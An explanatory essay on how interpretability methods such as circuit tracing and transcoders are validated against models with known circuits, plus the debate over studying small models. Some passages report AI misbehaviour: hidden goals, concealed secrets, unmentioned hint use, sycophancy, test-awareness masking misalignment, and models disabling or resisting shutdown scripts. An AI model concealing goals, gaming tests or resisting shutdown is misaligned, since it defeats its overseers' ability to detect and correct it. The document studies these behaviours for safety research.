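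The full set of sums also exposed mistakes in the labels. The researchers had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects totals ending in 5, based on ordinary text examples. They could correct the label because they could check every possible input. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes in a graph of a refusal would be much harder to notice.

### Whether the earlier explanation is a fair standard

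Neither of the earlier explanations is complete enough to be a reliable check on circuit tracing. Hanna and colleagues identified which parts of GPT-2 compare the years but could not determine conclusively how the MLPs do it. They found that the vectors entering the MLPs were arranged in order of start year, which suggested that GPT-2 represents numerical order in general. But when they removed the dimensions that held this arrangement, GPT-2's performance hardly changed. They concluded that the circuit might itself work partly as a lookup table. If it does, Goodfire's narrow features could describe the mechanism more accurately than the account they seem to contradict.

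The circuit also makes mistakes that a general understanding of "greater than" would avoid. When a sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year, the circuit is still active, and GPT-2 wrongly predicts a later year. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) re-examined the circuit and reported new insights, so the 2023 description was not final even before Goodfire's work.

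Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into a third, and they say the clock method may be one of several that a model uses at once. Their fitted helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models. Even tiny transformers trained only on modular addition can learn different algorithms.

When two methods disagree, at least one account is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is more informative when the methods have different weaknesses. Path patching and circuit tracing both find a path from the start year to GPT-2's later MLPs, so that part of the explanation is better supported than it would be by either method alone. Researchers can measure a method's error rate only on models whose correct circuits they already know.

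### What this implies for production models

Production graphs may have the same problem, because it seems to come from the sparsity penalty, which companies also use. Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific in larger transcoders, so extra computing power may make this problem worse.

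None of this proves that a given production graph is distorted in the same way. The model might really use a lookup table, and its transcoder might have been trained on much more varied data than Goodfire's 100 million tokens. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that a transcoder has to match the model's state at every step, not just its final answer. This limits how far the transcoder can depart from the model, but the note shows that its mechanism can still differ. The transcoder's design matters too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in a real model.

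The distinction can affect a safety decision. If a company's graphs show a separate narrow feature for each kind of harmful request, the company might conclude that the model has memorised a list of harms and will miss a new one. But the model may represent harm on a common scale that the transcoder has split into separate features. Before relying on the graphs, the company could test this by running related prompts, including some about kinds of harm that are not on the list.

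### Why outsiders are well placed to do this

Researchers can run the whole greater-than comparison on GPT-2 Small with modest hardware. The main constraint is time; Goodfire describes the original experiments as "elegant but labor-intensive". University researchers can't trace production models, so they give up no production traces by spending time on this work.

Outsiders may also have less at stake in the result. There is no sign that Anthropic or Goodfire hid anything, since both published findings that were awkward for a method they use. But Goodfire chose which features to show, and a company that relies on circuit tracing has less reason to spend months looking for its failures. Academics also build careers on particular methods, so a check is more convincing if the people who run it developed neither of the methods.

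An obvious next experiment is to select Goodfire's features again using all the start years, then apply the test from 2023. Only the selected features would receive the original sentence, and the rest of GPT-2 would receive the 01 version. The resulting margin could be compared directly with the 72.7 points that Hanna and colleagues measured for their circuit.

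## Test models whose correct circuit is known in advance

Researchers could not use the 2023 account of greater-than in GPT-2 to check whether Goodfire's graph was right, because Hanna and colleagues had inferred that account from the finished model using methods that can also be wrong. Every ordinary language model has this problem, because training adjusts the weights to improve predictions without recording the algorithm that results. To get ground truth, a correct explanation that doesn't depend on the method being tested, researchers have to choose the mechanism first and then build a model that uses it.

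### Scoring a graph against a known circuit

Suppose that a model's known circuit has 10 edges, and that a circuit-finding method returns 12, of which 8 are right. Two numbers describe the result:

- Precision, the share of returned edges that are right, is 8/12, or about 67%.
- Recall, the share of true edges that the method found, is 8/10, or 80%.

So a third of the edges the method returns are wrong, and it misses a fifth of the edges in the true circuit. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.73. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If the model had 100 possible edges, the method would classify 94% of them correctly, but a method that returned no edges would still score 90%.

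Most methods rank the edges and keep those above a threshold. If lowering the threshold in this example gave 20 edges, including all 10 true ones, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 50%. Researchers also set a threshold when they prune an attribution graph, by deciding how much of the influence to keep. AUROC, the measure from the CodeCircuit study, doesn't require a threshold because it scores the whole ranking of edges.

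### Programs compiled into weights

The most direct way to know a model's algorithm is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Operations on one position at a time become MLPs, and operations that combine positions become attention heads.

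One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Build the model, giving each variable its own part of the residual stream.
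6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the resulting model, an MLP marks every "x" and an attention head averages the marks. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because Tracr always alternates the two types and starts with attention. If an interpretability method assigns a role to either of those layers, its result is clearly wrong.

Lindner and colleagues proposed such tests but left them to others. In their own experiments, they compressed the residual stream, and the compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and put less important ones in superposition.

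Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and without compression nothing is in superposition. When an MLP's inputs and outputs are categories, Tracr builds it as a lookup table. A transcoder that splits everything into narrow features could therefore perform very well on a Tracr model and still split up the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in models that add numbers.

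### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, to get known circuits in networks with more natural weights. They trained 85 of the transformers to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

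The researchers assign each step of the known circuit to a part of the network. During training, they run both on one input, but replace the value of a step and the activity of its assigned part with those a second input would have produced. The training penalizes any difference between the network's output and the circuit's.

With this penalty alone, parts of the network outside the circuit can still affect the output. For example, a network with three parts might compute 3x + 2 correctly while two parts that aren't in the circuit also affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activity of the parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. Training a network usually took one to eight hours on a single workstation graphics card.

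They then tested five circuit-finding methods on these 16 networks. ACDC, which intervenes on edges and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients, did poorly in its basic form. When it used integrated gradients, which average gradients over several steps, its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

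Each node in an *InterpBench* circuit is a whole attention head or MLP, so the circuits are coarse, and each network performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test. They also acknowledge that the ground-truth circuits may not be entirely correct. When they set activity to zero instead of swapping it, some parts outside the official circuit affected the output.

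### Synthetic features with known directions

Testing feature-finding methods takes many more features than these networks have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispensed with the network and generated artificial activations:

activation vector = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is the known direction of a feature, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant vector. The standard benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. About 34 features are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

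An autoencoder is given only the finished vectors and has to recover the directions from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their autoencoders 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because autoencoders for real language models probably also have too few. They measured how well each autoencoder rebuilt the vectors, how closely its features matched the true directions, and how well each feature detected the true direction closest to it, reported as an F1 score.

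| Design | How it limits the active features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Limits them as BatchTopK does, and must also rebuild the vector from small subsets of its features | Best at recovering features, with F1 of about 0.88 at its peak, but poor reconstruction |
| Matching pursuit | Picks features one at a time, each to explain what is left | Best reconstruction, poor recovery |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch | Close to JumpReLU on every measure |
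| JumpReLU | Removes activations below a learned threshold | Close to BatchTopK on every measure |
| Standard L1 | Penalises the total amount of activation | Best match to the true directions, but only when feature strengths varied widely |

Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the information was in the vectors and the autoencoders failed to extract it.

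As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors more accurately but recovered the true features less well, because it had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. The fine-tuned replacement model of GPT-2 raised a similar worry, since its predictions improved while its graphs got slightly worse. In that case, however, nobody could compare the features with correct ones.

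The benchmark can also test other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes 35 autoencoders trained on this data, plus three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" that uses the true directions and activations. One damaged version has shuffled decoder vectors, so its features write in the wrong directions. A sound measure should rank the oracle first and the damaged versions last. The replacement score would benefit from a similar check.

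*SynthSAEBench* cannot test a circuit, because it contains no computation. It also assumes that every feature is a single direction, which excludes structures like the helix. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the assumption about directions. Their results show that the autoencoders have a problem of their own, but can't show that real models satisfy the assumption.

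### Tiny networks that resist explanation

*AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The networks learned their algorithms in training, so no circuit is known in advance to compare an explanation with. ARC instead asks whether an explanation can be used to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples.

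It judges such a prediction in two ways. The first compares the prediction's error with the error from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. The second, surprise accounting, measures in bits the coincidences that remain unexplained or must be checked as part of the explanation. An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network.

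ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest network, ARC checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights (14 bits), made 4 comparisons (4 bits), and confirmed that two pairs of numbers agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (22 bits). These total 40 bits, which is plausibly about how much information training put into the network.

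The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and ARC could describe five of them. One roughly tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected for the same approach. ARC used the idea behind the five neurons to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. Knowing a good algorithm for the task was therefore not enough to explain the trained network. Similarly, a graph of a large model may show a sensible way to solve a problem without explaining how the model solves it.

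Circuit tracing looks for the main steps behind one output, so a graph can be useful without meeting ARC's much stricter standard. The networks for the second-largest-number task are also recurrent and have no MLP layers for transcoders to replace. The collection includes transformers too, but circuit tracing would still need a different measure of success on them, because one graph does not predict a network's overall accuracy.

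### Language models with planted secrets

Researchers can also train a known behaviour into an ordinary language model and see whether an investigator finds it. They call such a model a model organism, and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) cites Marks and colleagues (2025) among the earlier work. It adds three families of models, each with a different kind of secret: a word such as "gold", an encoded instruction that the model follows, or the user's gender. All of them conceal the secret when asked about it directly. The study measures how often an auditor uncovers the secret, and many of its techniques substantially improved that rate.

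In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator examined the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

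These tests are closer to a real safety investigation than tests on Tracr programs are, but only the model's behaviour is known in advance, not the circuit behind it. An investigator can pass by asking the model clever questions, without understanding how it works inside. To show that attribution graphs help, a study would have to compare investigators who have graphs and good prompting tools with investigators who have only the prompting tools.

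Some planted behaviours also reveal part of the mechanism. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3 to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. They then used Gemma Scope 2's cross-layer transcoders, which were trained on the original model, to look for unusual activity in the altered one. On questions this model can answer only with the hint, an attribution graph should show a strong path from the hint to the answer. Checking for that path would test whether the graph connects the hint to the answer, but not whether the steps in between are right.

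In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model with a hidden goal that they already knew. They showed that graphs can describe how a known goal affects an answer, but not that graphs would help someone discover an unknown one.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four natural models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The four tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. These models have no known circuit, so the benchmark can't use precision and recall. It measures faithfulness (f) with the same ratio that Arora and colleagues used for their Llama neurons, but it fills in activity from a second version of the prompt that has a different answer, instead of average values. Suppose the model's preference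 for the original answer is 5 normally, 3 when only the circuit is intact and −3 when the benchmark replaces everything. Replacing everything lowers the preference by 8 points and keeping the circuit intact recovers 6 of them, so f = 6/8 = 0.75.

A large circuit can score well by including most of the model, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so a higher f raises it, even above 1. f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that perform better than the full model as well as those that perform worse. The distance is usually the better guide for a safety investigation, because the investigator wants to know what the model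 does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

Random circuits had a distance of about 0.7. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average, with distances of 0.03 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama. Its success in *InterpBench* therefore extended to natural models.

Mueller and colleagues included one network with a known circuit, trained as in *InterpBench*. Measuring every edge's effect exactly, by swapping each one in turn, gave the best faithfulness result on GPT-2's indirect-object task, a distance of 0.02. On the known circuit, the same method had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random ranking. They suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of changing many together. A method that does well on faithfulness still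 needs a test against a known circuit, although these two results don't prove that a faithful circuit can be the wrong one, because they come from different networks.

A separate part of the benchmark tests which units best capture a given concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. On the easier science questions in Gemma-2-2B, swapping selected entries of the model's own vectors changed the answer as predicted 63% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 54% for sparse autoencoder features. The benchmark has public leaderboards and was the basis of a shared task in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked especially well for finding circuits.

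### Few tests of attribution graphs

As published, none of the main benchmarks scores attribution graphs made with transcoders.

| Test | What the researchers know | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracr* | The whole program | Compression of its own models |
| *InterpBench* | Which heads and MLPs the circuit uses | Five circuit-finding methods |
| *SynthSAEBench* | Every feature, but no circuit | Sparse autoencoders |
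| *AlgZoo* | The network's accuracy | ARC's explanations |
| *AuditBench* | The hidden behaviour | An investigator with various tools |
| *MIB* | The model's output, plus one known circuit | Circuit-finding methods, autoencoders and other ways of finding concepts |

Researchers have tested transcoders on mechanisms they built themselves, but only very small ones. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025), who works at Anthropic, trained transcoders to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. They normally recovered the right features, one for positive and one for negative values of each number. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a separate feature for that list, which let it use one active feature instead of three, even though the original function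 treats the list like any other.

Olah removed the false feature by adding a training penalty for cases where small changes in the input affect the transcoder's output differently from the original's. He calls all of this very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be the right target for models with superposition. A university group could try the penalty on GPT-2.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* includes a case closer to a real graph. It uses a two-layer network with weights set by hand to compute whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final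 answer directly. A graph built from these features would omit every true edge from the comparisons to the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because it rises only a little when an active feature writes to one more layer, but much more when another feature activates there. The transcoder had 32 features per layer for only 16 inputs, so it had plenty of room to memorise them. Researchers still need to find out how often the same thing happens in a network that can't be memorised.

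Outsiders could fill this gap by scoring complete attribution graphs, including attention, pruning and error nodes, on networks with known circuits. They could not simply run circuit-tracer on *InterpBench*, because the benchmark's known circuits are made of whole heads and MLPs, which are too coarse for a graph of features. Its circuit for indirect objects also depends heavily on attention, which standard graphs don't explain. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that each contain several circuits, with each known variable occupying part of a layer. Such networks would suit attribution graphs much better.

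The scoring would also need a rule for split features. If a transcoder represents one true variable with ten features, a strict count would mark most of the graph as wrong, even if the graph shows the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated form. Olah treats this loss of simplicity as a separate and less serious problem than a false mechanism. Grouping the features before counting edges would distinguish the two problems, as long as the person who groups them doesn't know the correct circuit.

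With such networks, a group could compare the precision and recall of per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and plain neurons. It could also check whether graphs with higher replacement scores contain more of the correct edges. If they don't, that would cast doubt on Lindsey and colleagues' ranking of transcoder designs on GPT-2, which relied largely on replacement scores. Training the networks would take hours if they were about as small as the ones in *InterpBench*.

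### Whether artificial models are a fair test

Tests on artificial models may favor methods that suit artificial structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is only a minimum requirement. Autoencoders assume that features are directions, so a design that fails in a model built to make this true is unlikely to work on a real one. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for circuits. On this view, a method that passes still needs to be tested on something harder.

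The argument fails if the artificial model is harder in some irrelevant way. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores, and suspect that this hurt gradient-based methods. Attribution graphs also rely on gradients. A bad score on these networks could therefore come from their training, so researchers testing circuit tracing should check gradient sizes before blaming the method.

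Researchers can also measure how realistic a test is. Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with normally trained networks that had learned the same tasks, and found that the weights had similar distributions. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected, and the effect on accuracy was closer to the effect in normally trained networks than it was for compiled Tracr models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their synthetic data reproduced several patterns already seen in language models, including the good feature quality and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka autoencoders. This is reassuring about those patterns, but real models may have other important properties that nobody has thought to include.

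The best protection is to use several kinds of test with different flaws. Suppose a transcoder design finds the right edges in trained networks with known circuits and also scores well on faithfulness in Llama or Gemma. It is then unlikely that the same artificial quirk explains both results. If the design does well only on the artificial networks, a company has little reason to adopt it for a production model.

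## Weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over studying very small models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wanted models that fall between compiled programs and ordinary trained models. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict the next token, but forced nearly all the weights to be zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. People can read the resulting circuits without a transcoder. But the models need far too much computing power for what they can do, and researchers disagree about whether studying them, or any very small model, helps make frontier models safe.

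### Training with most weights at zero

The models share GPT-2's basic design, and most have eight layers. Gao and colleagues trained them on a 35-billion-token dataset of Python code written by two GPT-4 models. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

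A dense model can spread one concept over hundreds of entries in the residual stream. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron has only a handful of connections and can't read or write that many entries, so training pushes the model towards using few neurons and few entries for each concept.

The team looked for circuits using 20 tasks it wrote, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The circuits are very fine-grained. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

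For each task, the researchers trained a mask that switches nodes on or off, rewarding correct answers and penalising every node left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, so it gives the right token a probability of about 86% on average.

### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. In one sparse model, the circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

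1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head at the end of the string uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's signal from there, and this decides which closing quote the model writes.

Unlike a standard attribution graph, this circuit has no error nodes, because its parts belong to the model itself, and it includes what makes the head attend to the opening quote.

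Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task, much as Arora and colleagues did with neurons in Llama. The model still did the task when they fixed every value outside the circuit at its average, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. They acknowledge that these tests are weaker than causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant value with one from another input. The circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

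Across the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Part of this gap arises because the team measures a circuit's size by counting its edges, and nearly every possible connection between two nodes in a dense model counts as an edge. The comparison also leaves out transcoders, so it does not show that sparse circuits are 16 times smaller than attribution graphs.

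### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second head needs an average above 0.07 for the model to write two closing brackets. One open bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, so the model writes one closing bracket. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, so it writes two. But if the nested list runs to 200 tokens, the average falls to 0.01, and the model should make the mistake of writing only one.

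Gao and colleagues found this mistake in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This may be the most useful result in the paper, because a circuit from an artificial model predicted an error in ordinary ones. The result doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets the same way, since a small model might make the same mistake on a long list for other reasons.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they chose tasks that looked simple. Each took about a day.

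### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics cards get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form them. An H100 graphics card can do about 989 trillion operations a second with such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else.

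Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They would like to make a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Few universities could pay for that. The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Outside researchers can still study the weight-sparse models OpenAI has already trained, because the team released their weights and circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one of Gao and colleagues' coding models to test whether a single weight can have a meaning of its own. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, a far larger share than in dense models.

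Gao and colleagues propose explaining an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it. Before each attention or MLP layer, one "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. During training, a computation can start in one model and finish in the other, and the output must match the dense model's.

The team tried this on a dense model with four layers. They found the part of the sparse twin that records the type of quote, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

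With bridges, as with transcoders, the copy may not share the original's mechanism. Training tests only computations that switch between the two models once, so the mechanisms could still differ. If the method works on larger models, it may be most useful on narrow subjects. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse copy only on text about a subject such as refusal or deception, which would take much less compute than covering everything a model can do.

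### The case for explaining small models completely

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself rather than for OpenAI's team.

Gao gives two reasons for wanting complete explanations. First, behaviour may not reveal which of two explanations is true, such as whether a model is well-behaved or only pretending to be. He compares this to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Second, future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

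He hopes that complete explanations of small models will reveal recurring patterns, which researchers can use to make the method more efficient for the next larger model. A fully interpretable GPT-1 would then help them build an interpretable GPT-2. He does not claim that sparse training will scale.

The second reason fits awkwardly with this plan. If future systems are very different, they may not contain an attention head that averages brackets, or anything like it. More general knowledge, such as which tests expose a false explanation, would be more likely to still apply. Even among current models, there is little evidence of shared patterns. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can predict the same tokens poorly and still have different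 circuits.

One commenter under Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than a person could hold in mind. The commenter adds that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Even strong but incomplete evidence is hard to get. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts often compensate, and some attention heads push the output away from the right answer.

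This difficulty grows quickly even in Gao and colleagues' circuits, which perform simple tasks in a tiny model with almost all of its weights removed. The neurons and channels in the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Someone could check the other 32 in an afternoon. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more.

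The objection is strong against the goal of completely explaining a frontier model, which Gao himself says might not be possible. It is weaker against work on small models, where a complete account of one task is already close. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao wants to see and thinks much of it is more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. The commenter mainly objects to promoting a goal that is probably impossible.

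### A higher standard for small models

The Google DeepMind team wants researchers to start with a specific goal for making advanced AI safe, then find a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

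For open-ended exploration, the team recommends settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. It considers these so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team accepts that projects using them can be excellent, but wants those projects to have a more convincing goal and proxy task than others.

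In the comments, one reader defends the deliberately trained models, arguing that future systems may detect that they are being tested and try to hide things, so a model built that way could be a better stand-in for them than any current production model. A member of the team agrees for narrow tests of a specific prediction, and the reader agrees that free exploration works better on more natural models. The higher standard therefore applies mainly to exploration, and much less to the tests with hidden goals that other researchers have already run.

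The team also argues that work on models far from future systems contributes mostly methodology. As an example, it cites researchers it supervised, who used sparse autoencoders to find features for names that a model recognises. The result is similar to a finding in Haiku. The team says it mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for than for what it revealed about made-up answers.

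If that is right, a company would gain little from a circuit for closing strings but could gain a lot from a test that exposes unreliable graphs. This supports the validation work on GPT-2 and other small models, provided the researchers compare their method with simpler ones. It also counts against studies that only describe one more circuit in a small model.

The team adds that simple techniques suit researchers outside AI companies because such techniques need less computing power and software. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

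An outside group could do much of this without a model's weights, but the work takes so few resources that a company also gives up little by doing it. Simple techniques also don't remove the problem of access. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, and DeepMind's researchers say they can't properly investigate this because the models are closed.

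### Comparative advantage and curiosity

Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, a term it uses more loosely than economists do. It lists skills that interpretability researchers tend to have, such as manipulating a model's internal activity and testing several explanations of its behaviour. The team says it largely left its own access to frontier models out of the advice.

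The first commenter on the post objects to choosing projects this way. They expect that asking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years will steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

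Applied to the earlier example of a company and a university, the objection is that nobody can know in advance how many production traces a validation study is worth. Suppose 1 study in 100 turns out to be worth 30 traces and the other 99 are worth nothing. The average study is then worth 0.3 traces, so outsiders should still do the studies. But a funder who asked each group to show that its own study would probably be useful would reject all 100.

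The objection is to judging each project by its likely result. It does not undermine comparative advantage, which if anything makes universities a good place for long shots. But Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about the odds of success, because these examples leave out the curious people who found nothing. They also do not show that a tiny transformer is the best thing for a curious researcher to study.

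Other commenters reply that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI. One points out that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

Bau (2025), who runs an academic interpretability lab, answers Nanda in *In Defense of Curiosity* with the story of Galileo. Galileo improved a spyglass that a Dutch spectacle-maker had made by combining lenses, showed the Venetian Senate that it could spot distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a serious question about the planets, and Bau agreed and edited the post. The corrected story supports curiosity about a question that matters, which is close to what the DeepMind team recommends. The team's post also says that some of the field should follow curiosity alone, though its members disagree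 about how much.

Before either December post, Potts warned in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) against dismissing whole areas of research. He had seen neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of the field, and he worried about steering people away from topics that would later prove important. His list has the same weakness as the examples of Newton and Darwin, since it includes only fields that recovered.

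Potts gives little support to research on small models, however. He wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that show off a method in the hope that someone else will find a use for it. He also says that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, circuit analysis did not help to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

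### What counts as progress

Gao thinks researchers have good ways to measure progress toward complete explanations. They can check whether a description of a feature predicts when it fires, and whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. He wants the field to reward people for passing harder tests, even when the circuits they find look no more impressive than earlier ones.

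The DeepMind team distrusts interpretability measures that aren't tied to a practical task. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their reconstruction error, but could not tell what a lower error made possible. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. For example, it expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The fine-tuned transcoders on GPT-2 support this distrust, because they predicted better but did not produce better graphs. But a test on a network with a known circuit could also catch such a failure, without a practical task.

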